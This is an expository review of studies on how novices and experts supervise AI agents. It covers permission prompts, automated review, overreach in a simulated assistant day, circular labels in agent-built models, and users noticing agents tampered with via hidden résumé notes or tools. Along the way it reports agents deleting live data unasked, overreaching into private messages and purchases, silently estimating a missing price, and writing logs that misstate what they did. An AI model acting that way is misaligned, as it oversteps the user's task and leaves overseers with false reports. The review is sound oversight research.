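Novices were much more likely to give up once something had gone wrong. A session counted as troubled if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. The estimated value of troubled sessions roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Novices seem to have been getting stuck on simpler problems, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain why they gave up more often.

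Giving up may be the safest choice for someone who can't tell what went wrong, so it isn't necessarily careless. The abandonment figures are better evidence that novices struggle to correct an agent than that they miss its mistakes. Most of the improvement in success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so users may need only a working knowledge of the subject to direct an agent reasonably well.

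A software background made less difference to success than domain expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. These rates don't measure safety, since a user with no software background could get a working program after approving commands they did not understand.

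### Seniority in other coding tools

More senior developers seem more willing to accept code from an agent. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of the code editor Cursor, and Schulz summarizes the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents* on Cursor's website. For each additional standard deviation in years of experience, developers accepted agents' edits about 6% more often relative to the average. If the average acceptance rate were 50%, it would rise to about 53%. Junior developers, however, accepted autocomplete suggestions more often than senior developers did.

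Schulz suggests that senior developers may direct agents better, give them better-defined tasks, or be more confident in their ability to evaluate code. If either of the first two explanations is right, the agent's code was better, so accepting more of it was reasonable. The third is less reassuring, because confident developers can still misjudge code. The study found that experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the others.

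These acceptance rates, like approval rates for commands, don't show how much of what users accepted was faulty. Accepting an edit also differs from approving an action, because a developer can usually read the edit before relying on it and undo it afterward.

The Microsoft study found that junior engineers were somewhat slower to try a command-line agent, Copilot CLI. The two most junior groups had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying it than mid-level engineers, while engineers one level above the middle had about 22% higher odds. Managers did not differ clearly from mid-level engineers. Among engineers of all levels, colleagues' use of the tool was a much stronger predictor than seniority. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying it if over a quarter of their department peers had recently used it.

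This doesn't support the idea that juniors are rushing to hand over their work. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues also measured the output of Claude Code and Copilot CLI users. In weeks with three days of agent use, mid-level engineers completed about 21% more pull requests than in their own weeks without an agent, and the increase was larger for more junior engineers.

A larger increase in juniors' pull requests could mean that they benefited more, or that they checked less before submitting their work. The researchers recorded neither permission decisions nor the time engineers spent reviewing code, and they note that counting pull requests may miss declines in quality. They acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells these tools.

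The most direct log evidence on verification comes from *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), which examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had created on GitHub. The study divided 1,701 developers into a core group (the top fifth by share of a project's pull requests written or reviewed) and a peripheral group (everyone else). The table covers accepted pull requests.

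| What happened before acceptance | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic checks ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| All automatic checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| The developer modified the agent's work | 28.3% | 23.5% |

Here, the less experienced group, peripheral developers, did check less. They accepted agents' work without any automatic checks nearly twice as often as core developers did. These checks typically test whether the code works and follows the project's rules. Core developers also wrote more review comments on the pull requests that had any, although the effect was small. For both results, Cynthia and colleagues included only cases in which the same developer assigned the task and accepted the result, so the findings mostly reflect how one person handled an agent's work.

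However, projects usually run these checks automatically, and some projects may have none, so part of the difference could come from which projects the two groups work on. A peripheral developer who skipped the checks may also have tested the program by hand.

The peripheral developers were not necessarily beginners. All had contributed to software projects before coding agents became common, and a veteran programmer would count as peripheral in a project they had contributed little to. The study therefore measured familiarity with a project, which is closer to domain expertise than to software background. Its data end in August 2025, and both agents and people's habits have changed since then.

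These results don't contradict the finding that long-time Claude Code users grant broader permissions. A developer who knows a project well might let an agent run commands freely and then require its code to pass every test. But the Claude Code and GitHub studies covered different people and measured experience differently, so they can't show how often the same person does both.

### How risky were the approved actions?

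None of these logs shows whether experienced users' broader permissions led to more harm. Anthropic's figures on full auto-approve don't separate an agent in a sandbox from one with access to a company's live database.

Anthropic's February study estimated risk only for software that other companies had built on its models. In a sample of about a million actions, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the sampled actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, although Anthropic considers this an upper bound. Anthropic could not tell how experienced the people using this software were, and the study measured experience in a different group of users.

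A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code comes closer to measuring harm. It used a model to rate sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, judging how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

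Approving more actions one by one therefore may not have made newcomers safer. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic did not report a figure for full auto-approve, which long-time users chose more often, and we can't infer one from the auto mode results.

Most of this evidence also comes from software work, where people can often test a result before using it. Anthropic suggests that the shift from approving actions to supervising them may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking an agent's work requires as much expertise as doing it. Someone who asks an agent to prepare a contract can't test beforehand whether a clause will hold up in court.

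Logs may become less informative about users as automated review spreads. Cursor reports that its Auto-review mode interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. With so few user decisions recorded, differences between novices and experts will be harder to see in ordinary logs. That makes experiments such as Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid participants more useful.

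## Experiments on permission prompts

Unlike ordinary logs, experiments can include requests that researchers already know to be harmful, so they can measure catch rates directly. Two experiments from August 2026 did this. In one, professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the other, people who don't work in software blocked 59.6% of actions that went beyond their task. The experiments differ in almost everything that affects a catch rate, so these figures don't show that novices are better supervisors.

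### One dangerous command in a coding session

For the first experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

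The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while automated review blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlap. Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

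Adding the testers' refusals to those of automated review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to just 943. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that automated review missed, so they added little protection. They might have done better if they had seen only the requests that automated review flagged as doubtful, an arrangement the second experiment tested.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated review refused harmless commands in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer who refuses nearly every command will also catch most of the harmful ones.

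Human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. This fits the earlier research on habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Testers who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those tested late in a session.

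The testers also had little reason to protect the files, since none of the code was theirs and they could reasonably assume that the test environment was disposable. Some participants in earlier browser-warning studies also took risks because they were in a laboratory. Knowing they are being evaluated could make people more careful, but these testers didn't know that the prompts mattered. The same people would probably catch more than 13.6% on their own computers, though nobody has measured how much more.

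Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It built the automated review, benefits when customers let agents work longer without stopping, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The vendor's role offers some protection against bias, but the article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, the gap between people and automated review is very large. Even if the artificial setting had cut the human catch rate to a third of its normal level, people would normally catch about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of what automated review caught. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

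The published results don't separate testers by experience. A chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers", so most presumably had a software background. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with a software background can still miss a rare dangerous command, but it can't show whether people without one would have missed more.

### Plain-language requests for people outside software

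The second experiment tested people who don't work in software, using permission requests that anyone could read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited US residents through an online testing service, paid them $10 each and analyzed results from 113. No sponsor or employer funded the work.

Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain-language description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and nothing real was at risk.

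Yan compared three ways of handling permissions:

- Approval of every action: the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- Automated review: a model had judged the actions before the study. Eight ran without a prompt, and the other ten went to the participant.
- Rules written by the user: before the day began, participants set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never take such an action.

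| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and about 40% of the overreaching ones, so they could tell the two apart, though far from perfectly. Automated review allowed 96.9% of required actions. Completion was also high among participants who wrote rules, although their "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 required actions.

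Automated review passed ten actions to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. A person therefore approved every overreach action that went ahead, so the 53.9% for automated review reflects participants' approvals rather than a failure of the model. Blocking all ten actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport. The difference between 53.9% and 59.6% is too small to be reliable with groups of this size.

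The next table shows how often participants approved three of the overreach actions. For participants who wrote rules, it includes only those who saw a prompt for the action.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
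| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People can understand "permanently delete an old work timesheet" without knowing what `rm` does, but more than a third of participants still approved it in every design. Clear wording therefore solves only part of the problem. Unlike the photographer with the mislabeled folder, these participants had accurate information about what the command would do. They may have judged whether the action seemed acceptable without considering whether it was part of the task. Almost everyone allowed the airport call, perhaps because it looks helpful and has no obvious downside.

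### Why the users' own rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for 10. Rules written in advance should protect people from hasty decisions later, but an "ask first" rule only postpones the decision.

The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreach actions between them. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and the "go ahead" rules let 15 run without a prompt. Participants decided on the other 199 themselves, approving 133 and denying 66. In total, 97 of the 245 actions were blocked.

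Almost all of the shortfall comes from how people answered the prompts, and little of it from the "go ahead" rules. If people had approved those 199 requests at the same 40% rate as participants who were asked about every action, the rules design would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than asking about every action did.

Part of the higher approval rate could be a selection effect, because people with "never" rules saw fewer prompts, so the people who answered them were more permissive. But this can't explain all of it. Four of the 35 participants didn't see a prompt for the lounge pass because of their spending rules. Even if all four had refused it, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who approved every action.

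Not everyone was assigned to a group at random, since Yan added 19 of the 35 rule writers later to even out the numbers. In the full sample, rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Among the people assigned at random from the start, the difference was 25 points, but that comparison includes only 16 rule writers. The difference between rules and automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

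The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Earlier intentions had a limited effect. Before the task, participants answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read private messages that they hadn't asked it to touch. In 56 cases, a rule writer who had answered "never" to such a question later received a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

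For private information, a "never" rule would have worked better than "ask first". Every request for private data that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. "Ask first" probably looked like the cautious middle option, and it was a reasonable choice for people who didn't know what the agent would request.

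Participants rated their own control similarly high in all three designs, even though the rules let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person than approval of every action did. An inexperienced user's sense of control is therefore a poor reason to choose one design over another.

### Why 59.6% and 13.6% don't rank the two groups

Two more sources help show how much the setting matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests, half of which were malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, which gave different amounts of information.

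The other source is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people have played it over 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions. The game warns players that some commands are threats. It attracted interest on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so many players probably had a software background.

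| Experiment | What people read | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Plain descriptions | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | Short descriptions | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Details, history and combined effect | 50% | 75.8% |
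| scalex.dev | Commands, with a history log | About 34% | 66.3% |

The wording of a request can greatly change the catch rate. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. A short prompt makes the request look routine. The most detailed screen shows the user's original instruction, where the file came from and the combined effect of the steps.

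People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests with the simplest screen and 24.2% with the fullest. With the fullest screen, they also approved slightly fewer harmless requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%) and took about twice as long over a typical decision. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information. Reorganizing the same information around consequences lowered them by another 8 points, but with only 20 people per screen, this difference could be due to chance.

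Yan's plain descriptions therefore probably helped people catch more than they would have with shell commands. But the commands in Anthropic's experiment can't fully explain its low catch rate, because players of the game also read commands and caught two-thirds of the threats.

However, the players were looking for threats. Yan's participants were too, to some extent, because their only job was to judge the agent's actions and they had just answered questions about assistants that spend money or delete records without being asked. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study and didn't know that their answers to prompts were being studied, and that difference alone would lower their catch rate.

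The share of bad requests matters for a similar reason. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't remove the effect. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than when they reviewed the same 100 cases together. The effect has also proved difficult to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

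Reading a command is different from these visual search tasks, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be for permission prompts. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, assumes that each request looks more or less suspicious and that people refuse those above some threshold. Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. In the model, these rates mean that overreach looked, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious than required actions.

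When bad requests become rarer, a larger share of suspicious-looking requests are harmless, so a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should raise their threshold for rejecting a request. If the share of bad requests falls from 7 in 18 to 1 in 50 and the person adopts the threshold that minimizes mistakes in the model, they catch about 10% of bad requests instead of 60%, even though they are just as good at telling good requests from bad. If they raise the threshold only half as much, they catch about 31%.

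This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone who considers a lost photo archive much worse than a needless refusal should use a lower threshold. Still, the calculation shows that the rarity of dangerous commands could explain most of the gap between the two experiments, even with no difference in skill.

In Yan's experiment, people didn't block a larger share of overreaching requests when these were more common. Such requests made up 39% of the prompts for people who had to approve every action and 70% for those with automated review, but the second group blocked a slightly smaller share of them. This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency, because both percentages are far higher than in normal use and the second group knew that the agent was handling some actions itself.

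Session length explains less of the 46-point gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so the fairest comparison is with the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. Using that figure narrows the gap by only about 3 points. Session length would matter more in a longer study, because Yan's participants might also have become less attentive after 50 prompts.

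Finally, the experiments counted different things as bad. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while Yan counted anything beyond the assigned task, including the airport call. Many people would welcome that call, and excluding that one label out of seven raises the catch rate for approval of every action from 60% to 68%. Such disagreements are common. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) reports that when reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

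Clearly dangerous commands should be easier to catch than commands that go slightly beyond the task, at least for people who can read them. Players of the game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of passwords for cloud services. The most-missed command, `npm run analyze`, looks harmless because it runs a script stored elsewhere in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside address.

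This last difference should have helped Anthropic's testers, which makes their low catch rate more striking. But the rarity of the commands, the testers' focus on other work and the technical wording should all have lowered the rate, and no one has varied these factors separately to measure their effects. The two results therefore can't show whether people outside software are better or worse at answering prompts than professionals.

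### Comparing people on the same requests

No published experiment seems to have given the same permission prompts to people with different levels of experience and compared how many harmful ones each group caught, though two studies come close.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, participants chose a job candidate with help from an agent that had been biased by a hidden note in a résumé. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual. With only a general warning at the start, people with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed a problem 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for other participants. They also did slightly worse than the others with two stronger kinds of warning.

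Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and trust how it works without checking. The evidence for that is thin. The first comparison involves 69 technical people and 114 others, and a gap of 2.8 points could easily arise by chance in groups of that size. The paper also describes assigning about 100 people to each warning but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The data give no sign that technical expertise helped people notice manipulated agents, but they don't establish that it hurt.

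The other study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), showed 203 people scenarios in which an imagined assistant would share their data with other services if allowed. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either always or just this time. Those who described themselves as more familiar with AI tools chose "always" more often and "never" less often. This agrees with the usage logs, in which people with more experience of Claude Code gave it more freedom.

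It doesn't show that they were more careless, because this part of the analysis included only data that the tasks needed. In another part, the assistant also requested unnecessary data. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, compared with 38% when they recognized that it wasn't. Understanding what a task requires thus seems to help people refuse, which suggests that domain expertise helps. But Wu, Yang and colleagues don't report whether people familiar with AI recognized unnecessary requests more often.

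A direct test would not need many more people than Anthropic has already recruited. If inexperienced testers caught 10% of dangerous commands and experienced testers 17%, about 370 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to record time on the tool, domain expertise and software background separately, and show some participants plain descriptions of the commands and others the raw commands. Plain descriptions might help people without a software background much more than they help engineers. Which group reviews better would then depend on how the agent words its requests.

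## Studies of people checking an agent's work

A permission prompt shows the user which action to judge, but someone checking finished work has to decide where to look, often with no sign that anything is wrong. The photographer can open the archive and see that pictures are missing, but a statistical model or a travel budget may look complete even when it contains a mistake.

People find errors much more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that failed a set of checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily recognized faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the undetected defects and remained confident in the result. Some ran only generic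 checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

### A flaw that produces good results

Domain expertise should matter most for silent errors like these. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while they did a data-science hiring assessment with GitHub's Copilot, running a Claude model. There were five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. They had 30 minutes for the assessment, which job applicants had several days to complete without AI.

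The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data such as their working hours and meetings. The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a substitute label. When the researchers simply gave an agent the instructions, it built the label from the same variables it then used to predict that label.

Suppose the agent labels anyone who works more than 50 hours a week and never meets their manager as having left. It then trains a model to predict that label from working hours and manager meetings.

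| Employee | Hours per week | Manager meetings per month | Label the agent invents | Model's prediction | Did the person really leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 0 | Left | Left | Unknown |
| B | 52 | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Unknown |
| C | 38 | 0 | Stayed | Stayed | Unknown |
| D | 60 | 0 | Left | Left | Unknown |

The model is right every time only because it has learned the rule the agent used to create the labels, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict who leaves. In the researchers' trials, such models had a reported accuracy of around 90% or more, which a newcomer would probably take as success but a data scientist should find suspicious. Excluding the variables that define the label from the model's inputs would remove the circularity, but without data on real departures the model would still be only a demonstration.

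### What expertise changed

Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. These ratings measure domain expertise, not software background. Four of the five software engineers counted as novices, including one with more than ten years in the role, while two of the product managers counted as experts.

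The researchers scored each notebook, a document combining code, results and explanation, for completeness (whether it contained the required parts) and validity (whether the analysis made sense). They also tested whether participants understood what they had produced, for example by asking how the model defined leaving. The table leaves out people for whom a measure did not apply.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
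|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Trained a model with the circular label | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6% more complete than experts', so a manager who judged the work by whether every part was present would have preferred them. But novices understood much less of what they handed in. Five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts could not say whether the dataset recorded who had left, although the answer was in the instructions.

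Expertise helped less with the circular label. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had the flaw in their notebook, and none of them noticed it. Experts had it slightly less often than novices, but the groups were so small (six experts and nine novices) that the difference amounts to less than one person. Only two participants recognized or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists with high expertise scores.

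Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. Experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist handed the task to three subagents (additional agents that each do part of a job), did not examine their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time to review the result, so he could not use his expertise to find errors. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, describing how he usually worked.

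Two novice designers produced complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. One of them sent the agent only two prompts, first the instructions and then a question about whether the prototype met all the requirements. A novice software engineer had agents critique each other's work. That designer's notebook and the engineer's were both complete, and both contained the circular label. Asking an agent whether its work includes every required part doesn't reveal a flaw in how it made those parts.

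Reading the work carefully wasn't enough either. One designer tried to read the agent's output line by line, and another said she would keep reading even though she "cannot really pick out issues". Both their notebooks scored 38% for validity, yet both designers would have rated well on a measure of diligence based on time spent reading.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. About 70% caught the exclusion of people who had not adopted the software being studied. But nobody caught a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were almost zero. Participants could spot the first problem from the text alone, but they had to compare the text with the numbers to spot the second.

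Novices also tended to overestimate their involvement. Before the task, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they usually leave to an agent, and the researchers later used the same scale to rate how much they left to it during the task. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more. The comparison is imperfect because the first rating described participants' usual work and the task was unfamiliar to many of them, but it is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how closely they supervise agents.

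### Why the findings are hypotheses

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating, meaning that they are possible explanations for larger studies to test. Their 20 participants all came from one company, rated their own expertise, and did one task with one agent under a time limit.

Even the large gap in understanding is uncertain. Experts' scores varied so widely that, by a standard test, a gap of 29 points or more would occur about one time in eight if expertise made no difference. The researchers' clearest result was that the seven participants with high understanding produced notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the 11 with low understanding.

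Ma and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between taking time to understand the work and finishing it. That is plausible, but participants who had built less also had less to explain. The time limit probably also exaggerated the trade-off. An expert who spends the first half hour exploring the data may produce a better result by the end of the day, but this study could not show that.

The measure of expertise also counts how often people do data science with AI, along with their years of experience and confidence. Someone could therefore score higher partly because they had used AI tools more, which makes it harder to attribute their understanding to domain expertise alone.

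In *EduPanel* (2026), experts missed many errors even though checking was their whole job. They reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. The study had no comparison group of novices, so it can't show how much the experts' experience helped.

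### Noticing that someone has tampered with an agent

Some errors in an agent's work come from an attacker. Li and colleagues studied 303 people using agents that had been secretly manipulated. Each participant was given three of nine tasks, such as answering email or planning a trip. The tampering affected what the agent read, its memory or its tools. The researchers counted participants as having noticed something if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual.

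Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. The table gives the paper's figures for the share who noticed something. "Technical" means people with advanced IT or coding expertise.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each of the agent's responses | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

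Stronger warnings seem to have helped. The share of people who could also describe what had gone wrong rose from 2.7% with the general notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert. Every task involved tampering, so the study could not measure how often people would have reported something unusual about an honest agent. But if the alert had only made people more suspicious in general, correct descriptions would probably not have increased so much.

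But even with an alert, participants usually missed the problem. The alert worked best where the result was easy to check. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter writing task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in trip planning. The percentages for the alert appear to be based on about 20 people per task, so the exact size of each increase is uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because people who are persuaded to check by a warning may still lack the knowledge or time to do it.

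Participants who saw stronger warnings but missed the tampering often said afterward that they trusted AI systems more. Some took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them.

### Do technical people notice less?

The figures point toward Li and colleagues' "Expert's Paradox" under all three warnings, but the gap is small.

The paper describes 8.6% as a share of participants, but it fits better as a share of completed tasks. No whole number of the 183 people in that group gives 8.6%, but if each person did three tasks, 47 of the 549 tasks does. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which would make sense if that includes anyone who noticed something in at least one task. The 8.6% figure may therefore somewhat understate how alert people were.

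On this reading, technical people who saw the weakest warning noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks, and the others did in 33 of 342. If technical people had noticed something at the same rate as the others, they would have done so in about 20 tasks. The gap is about six tasks, or about two people if the percentages refer to people. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in four if expertise made no difference.

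Combining the three warnings doesn't change the result much. Technical people noticed something in about seven fewer tasks than expected, out of 357, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Both calculations treat tasks as independent, although the same person did several of them. Allowing for that would probably make gaps this large more likely to arise by chance.

The paper reports inconsistent group sizes and doesn't explain them. This casts some doubt on the comparison between warnings as well, because that comparison relies on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

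The technical participants also did different tasks. The researchers gave the set with two coding tasks and a medical one to people with relevant backgrounds, so technical people may have faced tampering that was harder to spot. In the coding tasks, technical participants noticed something 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the others, some of whom may also have known how to code. These percentages fit groups of 22 and 37 people, in which case the gaps represent about two people and one person.

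Another result supports the paradox better. With the weakest warning, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. Chance is a less convincing explanation here, even though Li and colleagues tested ten factors. However, an advanced degree doesn't make someone an expert in trip planning or recruitment, so this result is weak evidence about domain expertise.

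The study also provides little evidence about newcomers to AI, because nearly 97% of participants used AI at least occasionally and 87% used it frequently or every day. The most frequent users noticed something 8.0% of the time and the rest 10.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bad experiences may have made people more alert. Participants who had experienced or heard of problems with AI noticed something 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. The first group also included people who were unsure, so the measure is loose. With ten factors tested, one result this strong could well be due to chance.

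It does fit what people say about themselves, though. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, one person recalled checking more after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it." If people become careful by discovering failures, experience with an agent makes them more careful only if they notice its mistakes. Users who don't notice them could work with the agent for a year and conclude that it makes none.

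How often participants said they double-checked AI output did not predict whether they noticed anything. Those who said they often or always did so noticed something 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those who said they did so less often.

### What first-time users struggle with

Newcomers also have trouble following what an agent is doing. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people who had never used an agent, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Participants used two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each tried two of three everyday tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development.

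Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one agent error, and many users did not realize something had gone wrong. Operator often froze without an error message. Some people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in.

Manus, by contrast, displayed a detailed log of its actions, but the log moved too quickly for people to follow, and several users ignored it. One participant who tried to read it did not know whether "clicking element" described a normal step or a malfunction. When the agents wrote code to make slides, another participant felt unable to judge whether the work was going well.

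The same newcomers sometimes questioned the results. One doubted a car rental price of $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist. They didn't need to understand how the agent worked to spot these problems. The researchers had deliberately chosen familiar tasks, so participants knew roughly what a reasonable answer would look like.

More time using the tool would probably have helped with the frozen screens and the jargon. But Shome and colleagues did not include experienced agent users, so they can't show how quickly these problems go away. Agents have also changed since 2025, and Operator no longer exists as a separate product.

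### Do activity records help people find errors?

An agent's activity record lists the steps it took, often with explanations and screenshots, so in principle people can use it to check work they didn't watch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some knowledge of agents.

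In the first study, participants found the standard records long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

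A record can also be wrong. One participant asked the agent to add food to an online order and read in the log that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is only rough because the designs came with different tasks. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests that a flowchart might mislead people because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong number at one step.

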